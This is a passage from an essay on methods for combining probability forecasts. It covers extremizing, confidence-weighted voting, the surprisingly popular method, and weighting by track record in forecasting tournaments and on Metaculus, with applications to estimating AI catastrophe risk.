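In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl and colleagues ask when a pool should instead be less extreme than the average, measured from the prior. They call this anti-extremizing. Their starting point is that every forecast contains the prior, so averaging two forecasts gives the prior too much influence. For Neyman's coin with separate flips, their formula gives each forecast a weight of 3/4 and the prior a weight of −1/2:

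3/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 2/3 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

The negative weight removes the extra copy of the prior. Shared evidence creates a similar problem, except that the pooler may not know what the shared evidence is. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example with the same kind of coin, flipped three times. It lands heads, tails, heads. Forecaster A sees the first and third flips and says 3/4, while forecaster B sees the second and third and says 1/2.

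The mean is 62.5%, but the three flips were two heads and one tail, so the right answer is 60%. The mean is too high because it counts the shared head twice. If the forecasters had instead seen four separate flips, with three heads and one tail, they would have made the same forecasts, but the right answer would have been 66.7%. The same pair of forecasts therefore needs anti-extremizing when the forecasters share a flip and extremizing when they don't.

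Whether an adjustment counts as extremizing depends on the baseline. Moving from 62.5% to 60% brings the forecast closer to 50%, so it isn't extremizing if the baseline is 50%. But a pooler who knew about the shared head would start at 2/3, the probability both forecasters would have given from that flip alone. The same adjustment moves the forecast away from 2/3, so relative to that baseline it is extremizing. The best baseline is the probability given all the information the forecasters share, which may be far from the raw frequency of such events.

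Anti-extremizing can be right even when forecasters share no evidence. When Lichtendahl and colleagues replace the coin flips with normally distributed evidence, their ideal pool is less extreme than the mean for a sizeable range of forecasts, and this range grows as forecasters share more of their evidence.

The published version of this work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports that on several data sets the fitted pool was less extreme than the average in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. The earlier version used data on loan defaults and faulty used cars, and its forecasters were three statistical models trained on the same records. Such models probably share more information than people do, so the percentages may not apply to human panels.

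Bracketing is easy to check, though, and it describes the dispute over AI well. The worried group's 20% and the skeptics' 0.12% lie on opposite sides of any baseline between them. Extremizing is most justified when people with separate evidence all move the same way from a common starting point, which the two camps have not done.

Neyman suspects that a pooler should extremize less when forecasts vary less, because similar forecasts suggest that the forecasters have overlapping information.

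### Where to get a baseline

Weather records can provide the baseline for daily rain, but most forecasting questions have no such record. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) suggests using the share of a platform's past questions that resolved "yes" as the baseline, together with the factor from Neyman and Roughgarden. Sevilla tried this on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, where the share was 36%. All the pools in the table give more weight to recent forecasts.

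| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of log odds | 0.116 |
| Same, extremized from 50% | 0.111 |
| Same, extremized from 36% | 0.106 |

Changing the baseline helped about as much as extremizing had. But the 36% came from the same 899 questions, so a forecaster at the time could not have known it exactly. Sevilla acknowledges this and reports that the share was fairly stable over time, which reduces the advantage of hindsight.

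Sevilla recommended the historical baseline only hesitantly, partly because it lacked academic precedent. Neyman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that the theory concerns estimates of quantities such as economic growth, and that applying it to log odds is a further step. Neyman also found it unclear what a "prior" means for a mixed collection of questions, and thought the factor should ultimately come from data.

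One reader replied that 50% is just as arbitrary as a historical rate. If the reason for extremizing is that separate evidence has moved people away from a common prior, the baseline should be as close as possible to that prior, and a historical rate is probably closer than even odds. The reader suggested two better baselines. One is the pooled forecast from an earlier round of the same question, which already includes the evidence everyone had by then. The other, for use with experts' forecasts, is the pooled forecast of a second group trained in calibration but with little knowledge of the subject.

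Both suggestions address a weakness of the platform-wide rate, which gives little information about any particular question. With a baseline of 36% and a factor of 1.73, a pooled forecast of 5% falls to 0.9%. If the event belongs to a class that happens 1% of the time, the same factor should raise the forecast to 15%. Using the platform-wide rate can therefore improve forecasts on average over hundreds of ordinary questions and still move forecasts of rare events in the wrong direction.

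AI catastrophe has no historical rate, and forecasters may not share a prior, since much of their dispute is about where to start. Suppose a worried expert thinks 10% was a reasonable starting point, a skeptic thinks 0.1% was, and their panel's pooled forecast is 5%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 away from the worried expert's baseline lowers the forecast to 3.5%, while using the skeptic's baseline raises it to 27.6%. The lower the starting point, the stronger the evidence must have been to bring the panel up to 5%, and extremizing multiplies that evidence. A skeptic who rejects the 27.6% would have to say that the panel's evidence overlaps heavily, or that the others never started from 0.1%.

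## Laboratory experiments: self-reported confidence as a weight

Some forecasters have better evidence than others, and the easiest way to find them is to ask people how sure they are. Psychologists have tested this mostly on questions with two possible answers, where each person picks one and estimates the chance that it is right.

### Three kinds of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" to mean extremity (how close a forecast is to 0 or 1), self-rated expertise in a subject, or a separate rating of how sure someone is about a particular answer or forecast.

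On a two-choice question, extremity and sureness are the same thing, since someone who answers "no" with 95% confidence has given "yes" a probability of 5%. With probability forecasts, the more extreme forecast can be the less sure one. Suppose forecaster A sees one flip of Neyman's coin, whose bias is unknown, land heads, while forecaster B sees 98 other flips, half of them heads. A says 2/3 and B says 1/2. B's forecast is less extreme but rests on far more evidence. Someone who saw all 99 flips would say 50.5%, whereas the simple average is 58.3%. A separate rating of sureness could correct this, because no one can tell from the two probabilities alone who saw more flips.

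Weighting by extremity is harder to justify, because the logarithmic pool already gives extreme forecasts more influence. With equal weights, it combines forecasts of 1% and 30% into 6.2%. If the pooler treats 1% as the more confident answer and also weights each forecast by the size of its log odds, the result drops to 1.8%, because the extremity of the 1% forecast counts twice.

*Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that counts each person's confidence only once. If people's evidence is independent and their confidence is calibrated, the best weight for a vote cast with confidence c is the log odds of its being right, ln(c / (1 − c)). Suppose one student is 76% confident that a suspect is innocent, and two are each 51% confident that the suspect is guilty. The majority verdict is guilty, but the weights are 1.15,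 0.04 and 0.04, so the weighted votes favour innocence by 1.07, which corresponds to a 75% probability that the suspect is innocent.

Each weighted vote is that person's log odds of innocence. The rule adds them up, which is the same as taking the logarithmic pool (59% here) and extremizing it away from 50% by a factor of three, the number of voters. So on a two-choice question, confidence-weighted voting needs no information beyond the probabilities.

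### Pairs who share their confidence

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of people to watch two brief displays of six striped patches and decide which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person first answered alone. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar ability did better together than their better members did alone.

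The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is how sharply their answers responded to differences in contrast. A model in which the two people share only their confidence predicted the pair's sensitivity:

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The formula predicts that two equally sensitive people gain 41% in sensitivity by working together. It also predicts that a pair does worse than its stronger member alone if the weaker member has less than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's sensitivity. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 11 pairs by secretly adding noise to some people's displays. Most of the very unequal pairings did worse than their better member, as predicted.

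A pair can do worse than its better observer because the two share only their confidence. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, which uses the same model, defines confidence as the contrast a person perceived divided by that person's own noise. A poor observer can therefore feel as sure as a good one, and the pair then weights them equally. If the pair also knew how noisy each observer was, it could discount the poorer one and would never do worse than the better one. Confidence helps to show which questions a person is likely to get right, but it does not fully correct for differences in general ability.

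Bahrami and colleagues also tested the effects of confidence and feedback separately. When 14 pairs could share their answers but not their confidence, they did no better than their better members, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Another 11 pairs talked freely and did better than their better members, even though they never learned the right answers. This suggests that sharing confidence may help on questions without known outcomes, at least when the people are about equally good at the task.

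### Taking the more confident answer

People don't need to talk to each other to get this gain. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do the same visual task alone, then grouped them into 19 pairs whose members had similar scores. For each question, Koriat took the answer of the more confident member. This rule got 69.9% of answers right, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the answer of the most confident of three people raised the figure to 71.9%. The rule also worked for questions about which of two European countries was larger or had more people.

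Koriat first rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average confidence and the same spread, which stops habitually confident people from winning every disagreement. In *Does interaction matter?* (2014), Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues tried the rule on 29 pairs whose members were not matched for ability. The rule beat the better member only when the weaker one had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity. Rescaling helped pairs of similar ability but hurt unequal ones, probably because it erased real differences in skill as well as temperament.

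Using the raw ratings also has a problem. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same expression of confidence can mean very different things from different people. The pairs in the study by Bang and colleagues dealt with this partly by following the member whose confidence was the better guide to accuracy. Pairs whose members differed in ability did better than the formula. A pooler would need scored answers from each person to do the same.

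Meyen and colleagues tested the full voting rule with seven groups of three students. Each student watched a rapid sequence of red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or one that produced 60% red. The three students saw different sequences from the same coin. Majority voting picked the answer that the combined evidence supported in 66.7% of trials, and confidence-weighted voting did so in 76.2%. The groups also reached 76.2% by discussion, although they weighted their members more equally than the formula prescribes.

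These conditions favoured confidence weighting. The students had independent evidence, earlier research had found people well calibrated on this task, and the researchers designed two of the four scenarios so that one confident person should outvote two unsure ones. Forecasters who have read the same reports have less independent evidence. They are more like several radiologists looking at one X-ray, which is Meyen and colleagues' example of how the independence assumption can fail.

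### When most people are wrong

Koriat then deliberately included many questions that most people get wrong. In one task, people judged which of two irregular lines was longer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Whose answer counts | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Member with the better overall score | 81.6% | 25.0% |
| Member with the worse overall score | 80.6% | 26.3% |
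| Whoever was more confident | 85.0% | 17.1% |
| Whoever was less confident | 77.1% | 34.2% |

On questions that most people got wrong, accuracy was highest when the less confident answer was chosen and lowest when the more confident one was. Koriat found the same pattern when people compared the areas of shapes and when they answered general-knowledge questions.

Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a common stock of clues and feel confident when the clues that come to mind agree. They are therefore more confident when they choose the popular answer, which is usually right. If two people disagree about whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, the more confident one is probably right. But if they disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is probably wrong, because the popular answer is Sydney.

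In the line task, the rule gained 3.5 percentage points over the better member on ordinary questions and lost 7.9 on misleading ones. At those rates, it beats the better member overall as long as misleading questions make up less than about 30% of the total. This helps someone answering hundreds of ordinary questions, but it does little for someone with a single question who can't tell which kind it is. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, quoted in The Psychologist, asked whether any cues could identify misleading questions in advance.

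Skeptics and worried experts can each argue that the other side's clues about AI catastrophe are misleading. Skeptics can point to a long record of failed predictions of doom, and worried experts can reply that survivors would find such a record however high the risk had been. Neither side's confidence helps to settle which clues are misleading.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a method for cases in which the majority may be wrong. It has four steps:

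1. Ask everyone for an answer, yes or no.
2. Ask everyone what percentage of the others will answer yes.
3. Average those predictions.
4. Choose yes if more people said yes than the average prediction, and no if fewer did.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. "Yes" then gets fewer votes than people predicted, so the method picks "no".

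Prelec and colleagues constructed two idealized questions, on which everyone reasons perfectly, to show why votes and confidence are not enough to identify the correct answer. One asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
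| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence ratings are identical for the two questions, so any formula based on them alone must give both the same answer and get one wrong. The predictions differ because the voters know how common a "yes" would be if the statement were true and if it were false. For Philadelphia, 95% of people would say yes if it were the capital and 67% would if it weren't. Nobody is certain whether it is, so everyone predicts a figure between those two, which is higher than the actual vote of 67%.

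Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. On the 290 items for which they measured confidence, the method made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. These figures imply that confidence weighting made about 15% fewer errors than the majority vote. The method also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

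The choice of questions probably made the method look more useful than it would be where majorities are usually right, since the method is meant to correct wrong majorities. The state capital questions paired every state with its largest city, which is what misleads people in the Philadelphia example, and the researchers balanced the general-knowledge quiz so that a pilot group's majority was wrong on about half the questions.

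The art task more closely resembles forecasting rare events. Most works sell for under $30,000, so people who don't recognise a piece sensibly guess low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Each vote already reflected the same base rate, so tallying the votes counted it repeatedly. The surprisingly popular method reduced the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

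Later methods apply the idea to numerical estimates. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) asks judges for their own estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. The guess depends more on evidence that the judges share than their own estimates do. Suppose a panel's forecasts average 10%, but its members expect the others to average 6%. Their private evidence probably supports a higher forecast, and a simple average may be too low because it counts the shared evidence more than once. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, use such guesses to set weights that correct for this repeated counting.

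In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) built a similar method for probabilities, which outperformed the existing approaches they tried on 500 yes-or-no problems. The version they tested also extremized the pooled forecast, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement. Other researchers use the same information differently, by scoring people on how accurately they predict others' forecasts.

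These methods are not guaranteed to work with every kind of respondent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) pooled answers from AI models and found that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote. The researchers propose an inverted version of the rule instead.

Prelec and colleagues point out that their method needs no verifiable outcome, which would make it attractive for AI risk. But it relies on people inferring others' views from their own evidence, and many AI experts have seen published surveys of their colleagues. If they repeat those figures when asked to predict others' answers, their predictions will match the actual answers and no answer will be surprisingly popular. The method also picks an answer from a list, so someone choosing between 0.5% and 5% would first have to divide the scale into ranges.

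### Self-rated expertise and real events

Some people already know or can see the answers to quiz questions and visual tasks. A forecaster may know a subject well and still be unable to foresee an event in it, so self-rated expertise could predict quiz scores without predicting forecast accuracy.

There is little direct evidence. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies, on American football games, the 2018 US midterm elections and basketball games. In the election study, people who rated themselves as experts did worse than the whole sample. This shows that selecting self-rated experts can reduce accuracy, but not that they are usually worse, because the races all took place on the same day and were probably affected by the same surprises.

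In *Wanted*, an essay on crowd forecasting, the economist Robin Hanson reports a more favourable result for confidence. The contributions that improved accuracy most were more extreme, more recent and more confident, and came from people who contributed more often. In DAGGRE, a forecasting system Hanson worked on, a few dozen of the thousands of participants supplied most of the value. Because these four traits go together, we can't tell from this result how much confidence would add if we already knew who the frequent contributors were.

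The two findings are compatible. Hanson's finding is about confidence in a particular contribution, as in most of the laboratory experiments, while the election result is about expertise in a subject. A person may be good at judging which questions they can answer but poor at judging how they compare with other people. The size of a bet also signals confidence in a particular forecast, but overstating that confidence costs money.

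### Self-rated expertise in AI risk work

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used self-rated expertise to decide who would answer which questions. They surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. They rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

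Counting only the ratings of people who claim expertise in a risk gives them a weight of one and everyone else on the panel a weight of zero. These raters estimated that, without additional efforts to reduce the risks, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, among other harms, so these figures are not estimates of existential risk.

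The experiments give some support to letting people skip questions they know little about, but less to treating those who do answer as the most accurate. People may specialise in a risk because it worries them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas. They also warn that their experts may be less well calibrated than skilled forecasters.

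The effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose 60 people claim expertise in a risk and give it an average of 15%, while the other 212 would have said 7%. The published figure would be 15%, but the whole panel's average would be 8.8%, below the study's 10% reference level. The confidence interval would not account for the difference, because it reflects only variation among the people who answered. Asking everyone to rate a few risks outside their specialty would show how much the selection matters, but lower figures from the outsiders would not alone establish which group was right.

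Using the surprisingly popular method would require asking participants in the first round to predict others' answers, because from the second round on they could see histograms of what the others had said.

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) uses self-rated expertise as a numerical weight in a model that estimates how often attackers will exploit software vulnerabilities in an organization. In an initial survey, experts estimate how well each security control prevents attacks and rate their own expertise on a scale of ordered labels. The model multiplies each response by that expert's self-rating.

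Shaffer and Voicu concede that this arithmetic is not valid, because the labels rank levels of expertise without measuring the distance between them. Suppose three experts estimate that a control stops 90%, 60% and 50% of attacks, and rate their expertise at 5, 2 and 1. The weighted average is 77.5%, compared with 66.7% for equal weights. If the same labels were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the ratings would be 4, 1 and 0, and the weighted average would rise to 84%, even though the experts had given the same estimates and chosen the same labels.

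Two features of the model limit the damage, and the Delphi estimates have neither. The model calculates the mean and median under both equal and expertise weights and uses the lowest of the four, so a confident expert can make the organization more cautious about its defences but never less cautious. It also updates the estimate with results from simulated attacks and other tests, which eventually outweigh the survey.

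## Forecasting tournaments: weights from past accuracy, and extremizing put to the test

Past accuracy is harder to overstate than confidence, but measuring it requires many questions with known answers. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament that supplied hundreds of them. IARPA supported five university teams, which competed to produce the most accurate forecasts from crowds.

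The Good Judgment Project won its forecasting tournament, but Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute part of its lead over a simple average of the crowd to training that helped people avoid common errors of judgment. The win alone is therefore weak evidence for the project's pooling formula, which needs separate tests.

### The questions, the scoring and the superforecasters

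Most questions asked whether a political or economic event would happen by a deadline. One from September 2011 asked whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership within four months, which it did not do. Atanasov and Himmelstein count 481 questions over the four seasons, and half were open for 81 days or less.

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) describes the project's first year. More than 2,000 people took part, from graduate students to political science professors. They received no prize money, but a public leaderboard showed who was doing best. The project randomly assigned them to training in probability, training in scenario analysis or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing others' forecasts, to join a team of 15 to 20, or to trade in a prediction market. Both kinds of training improved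 accuracy, and teams did better than people working alone.

Forecasters could change their minds at any time, so the project scored their forecasts for every day a question was open. Suppose someone says 40% for the first 60 days of a 90-day question and 90% for the last 30, and the event happens. Their Brier score is 0.36 on each early day and 0.01 on each late day, which averages 0.243. (The project used Brier's doubled scale, but all scores here are on a 0-to-1 scale.) People who joined a question late received the median score of their peers for the days they had missed. Those who skipped a question received the median score for the whole question, so they gained little by answering only easy ones.

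After each season, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental group to work as superforecasters in the next. They worked together in teams, so their later scores reflect good teammates as well as their own skill.

### The pooling algorithm, step by step

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, build a version of the project's approach from separate parts. It has four steps:

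1. Keep only the most recent forecasts, with a minimum of three. Ungar and colleagues instead let older forecasts fade, with a time constant of a couple of days.
2. Give each forecaster a weight proportional to accuracyˣ × effortʸ. Accuracy is 1 minus the person's average Brier score on other questions, and newcomers get 0.75, the accuracy of always saying 50%. Effort is how often the person updated their forecast on this question, divided by the highest number of updates anyone made.
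3. Take the weighted average on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds.
4. Multiply that average by one number and add another. A multiplier above 1 extremizes, while the added number moves every forecast up or down.

A computer uses resolved questions to fit x, y, the two numbers in step 4 and the share of forecasts to keep. The exponents x and y must lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose four people forecast the same event. The first has an accuracy of 0.90, has updated eight times and now says 15%. The second has an accuracy of 0.85, has updated four times and says 25%. The third is a newcomer who has updated once and says 40%. The fourth said 60% two months ago and has not returned. The table uses log odds instead of probits, sets both exponents to ½ and extremizes from 50% by a factor of 1.5.

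| Step | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all four | 35.0% |
| Drop the old forecast | 26.7% |
| Average the log odds instead | 25.4% |
| Add weights for accuracy | 25.0% |
| Add weights for effort | 21.4% |
| Extremize | 12.4% |

A pool that uses this formula to reward "past accuracy and effort" may mostly reward effort. Someone with an excellent Brier score of 0.10 can have at most 1.2 times the weight of a newcomer, while someone who updates eight times can have eight times the weight of someone who updates once.

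### How much each step added

Ungar and colleagues had little track record to use in the first year, so they weighted people by their scores on tests of intelligence, personality, political knowledge and numeracy. These weights helped least, reducing the influence of old forecasts helped more, and pushing the average away from 50% helped most. Weighting by self-rated expertise helped only slightly, because people were poor at judging how much they knew compared with everyone else.

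Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues had four years of data, so they could use real track records. They divided each improvement in accuracy into three parts: less bias (errors in a consistent direction), less noise (random error) and more use of relevant information. They tested each version of the algorithm by leaving out one question, fitting it to all the others and pooling the forecasts on the question left out.

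Recency and the accuracy-and-effort weights both helped, mostly by reducing noise. But Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that applying step 4 alone to an unweighted average did about as well as any combination of steps. Their test even favoured the weights, because a forecaster's accuracy score could include questions that resolved after the one being forecast.

For superforecasters, simple averaging did about as well as the fitted methods, except shortly before a question resolved. The researchers conclude that most of the remaining disagreement among these already accurate forecasters was noise, which averaging removes. A formula that treats this noise as separate evidence will extremize too much.

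### The fitted factors

Ungar and colleagues used an extremizing factor between 3 and 4. Powell, Satopää and colleagues later fitted a factor of about 3.4 in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, using 462 of the project's events with an average of around 500 forecasters each. Both factors are much higher than the 1.73 from the worst-case theory, but both apply to the mean of the probabilities, which random error pulls toward 50%.

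In their comparison, Powell and colleagues ranked forecasters and fitted the formulas on nine-tenths of the events at a time, then scored the results on the remaining tenth.

| Pooling method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.098 |
| Average of log odds | 0.063 |
| Mean, extremized | 0.061 |
| Mean of the five forecasters with the best records | 0.054 |
| Mean, extremized and adjusted for skew | 0.046 |

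Extremizing the mean reduced its Brier score by 38%, but averaging the log odds without extremizing gave a score 36% lower than the mean's. Most of the benefit of extremizing in this tournament could therefore be obtained by averaging log odds instead, and an extremizing factor of 3.4 would be too strong to apply to the averaged log odds.

The log-odds result depends on how Powell and colleagues treated answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which have infinite log odds. They changed these answers to 0.05% and 99.95%. If nine people say 20% and one says 0%, this gives a pooled forecast of 11.8%. Changing the zero to 1% instead, as Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues did, gives 15.4%.

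Extremizing also increases the penalty when the pooled forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. With a factor of 3.4, a forecast of 30% becomes 5.3%. If the event does not happen, the Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.003, but if it does, the penalty rises from 0.49 to 0.90. Extremizing therefore improves the average score only if events with a pooled forecast of 30% happen less than about 18% of the time. In the tournament, the mean was on the correct side of 50% for about 91% of events, so moving it further from 50% usually helped.

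Other data support extremizing but don't identify a particular factor. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their formula has a single adjustable number, which limits overfitting, and it outperformed several widely used methods.

Studies differ on whether to adjust forecasts before or after averaging them. Ungar and colleagues got much better results by averaging first and then extremizing. *Forecast aggregation via recalibration* (Turner, Steyvers and colleagues, 2014) reports that, among its simpler models, the best one corrected each person's forecasts first and then averaged the log odds. That method improved on the simple average's Brier score by 26.7%.

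The type of average may explain the difference. For forecasts of 60% and 90% and an extremizing factor of 2, averaging the probabilities and then extremizing gives 90%, while extremizing first and then averaging gives 84%. Averaging log odds gives 93.1% in either order, because doubling each number before averaging is the same as doubling the average.

### Listening to a minority

The method in the last row of the table above tries to find informed people without knowing their records. If most forecasters say 20% and a few say 90%, the forecasts have a long tail on the high side, called positive skew. Powell and colleagues measured the skew beyond what they would expect from the mean and spread alone, and used past outcomes to decide whether to move the pooled forecast toward the tail or away from it.

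In the tournament, the pool adjusted toward the tail was on the correct side of 50% for 95% of events, compared with 91% for the extremized mean. The researchers suggest that a few forecasters had found decisive evidence that was hard to get.

Powell and colleagues suggest at least 30 resolved events, with 30 forecasts on each, before using the adjustment. The need for outcomes is a problem for AI risk. Without them, we can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether a small group with very high estimates has seen something that others missed or is simply wrong.

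### Weights from contributions to the crowd

An accurate forecaster who always agrees with everyone else adds little to a pool. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen therefore measure each person's contribution, defined as how much worse the crowd's score becomes when that person is removed. They drop everyone whose contribution is zero or negative and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

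In the following example, the first event happens and the second does not.

| Forecaster | Event 1 | Event 2 | Own Brier score | Crowd's score without them | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.185 | 0.160 | 0.006 | 14% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 0.185 | 0.160 | 0.006 | 14% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 0.265 | 0.185 | 0.031 | 72% |

The simple average of all three forecasts has a score of 0.154. C has the worst individual score but the largest contribution, because C was right about the second event when A and B were wrong. A and B are duplicates, so removing either one makes little difference.

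In such a small crowd, the weights give one person too much influence. On these same two events the weighted pool scores 0.190, worse than the simple average. A contribution measures the effect of removing one person from an equally weighted crowd, so it is not necessarily the best weight. In a crowd of hundreds, one person is unlikely to dominate like this.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on forecasts from 420 users of a public forecasting website, each of whom had answered at least ten of 104 questions about current events. They calculated the weights for each question from the other 103. The table shows their results converted to Brier scores.

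| Pooling method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 0.135 |
| Equal weights, all 420 people | 0.163 |
| Weights from individual accuracy, best 220 or so | 0.199 |
| Weights from individual accuracy, all 420 people | 0.227 |

Contribution weights reduced the equally weighted pool's score by 28%, and about 60% of that improvement came from choosing whom to include. Weights based on individual accuracy made the pool much worse. One likely reason is that people chose their own questions, so someone could build a good record on easy ones, whereas contributions compare people with the crowd on the same questions. The size of the loss is still surprising, because weights proportional to people's scores would have stayed close to equal. The result may therefore depend on how the researchers turned scores into weights.

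Budescu and Chen then ran a fairer test on 90 new questions, updating the weights as each one resolved. Contribution weights did better than equal weights on 71 of them. They report an average improvement of 39%, but the mean scores in the same table imply a fall in Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121, or about 26%. The method did worse than equal weights on the 16 economic questions.

In a second study, they used forecasts of American football games by 93 fans. When they replaced a third of the fans with simulated experts whose largest errors they had reduced, the method identified all the experts by the third week and improved the pool's score by 15%. With only the real fans, it made the score 2% worse. As the theory predicts, weighting people of similar skill gains little.

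### How long skill lasts

Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' rankings in the Good Judgment Project correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. For traders in the project's prediction markets, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18.

A correlation of about 0.4 leaves a lot of room for luck. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% in one season are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the typical forecaster. The following season, we should expect them to be only about one standard deviation better, not counting any benefit from working in elite teams. That is still a real advantage, but a pooler who weighted them by their first-season scores without adjusting for luck would give them too much weight.

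Skill looks more stable within the same period. When researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, the correlation between accuracy on the two halves was 0.74. The halves share the same months and level of effort, which can change by the next season. The following table, also from Atanasov and Himmelstein, compares several ways to predict a person's accuracy. It omits the signs of the correlations. If a measure depends on particular questions, accuracy was measured on different ones.

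| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Making small updates instead of large ones | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Weighting forecasters by their closeness to the crowd works surprisingly well and can be done before any questions resolve. But for AI risk, it would favour people near the middle of whichever group the organisers invited. It would also penalise both camps for disagreeing, even if one of them was right.

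A track record needs more resolved questions for some uses than for others. In IARPA's follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (2018 and 2019 seasons), once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. In the first season, however, the number of forecasts someone had made was the most useful part of their record, and past accuracy became more useful only after more than 40 questions.

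Atanasov and Himmelstein advise asking at least 100 questions to identify the very best forecasters. You can spot a careless forecaster with twenty questions, but that is too few to rank two good ones.

Better measures of skill added little to the accuracy of the pooled forecast in the follow-up tournament. Some of them adjusted for the difficulty of each question and for how forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, and these predicted individual accuracy better than a plain average of past scores did. Weighting people by any of the measures improved on equal weights, but the weighted pools differed little, and in the second season the measures based on past accuracy all did about equally well. A rough estimate of skill therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of weighting.

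### Metaculus: better forecasters or more of them

Metaculus has used two pools at the same time. Its Community Prediction was a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts and ignored track records. Its Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to people with good records and also extremized. On 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each, the Metaculus Prediction was usually more accurate, although its advantage may have been smaller on questions with more forecasters.

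Keeping only the best forecasters did not work as well. The test ranked people by their reputation before each question opened, then took the recency-weighted median of the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. None of these groups clearly beat the full community. The top five did worse than everyone else combined, while the top 30 beat the rest only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. Removing the people with the lowest reputations also made the pool slightly worse.

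This seems to conflict with the Good Judgment Project's data, where the five best forecasters had a Brier score of 0.054 and the mean of the crowd scored 0.098. But the plain mean is easier to beat than the Metaculus median, which already favoured recent forecasts. A large crowd also has an advantage on Metaculus because someone is always updating, while forecasts from five excellent people who forecast once and leave will be stale months later.

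The reputation score also measured skill only roughly. Newcomers' scores started below average, so removing the lowest-scoring forecasters may have removed new people instead of bad forecasters. People who joined a question late usually earned fewer points, however good their forecasts were. A small group chosen with a more accurate measure of skill might have done better.

I'd draw a limited lesson from this: give good forecasters more weight, but be slow to throw the others out.

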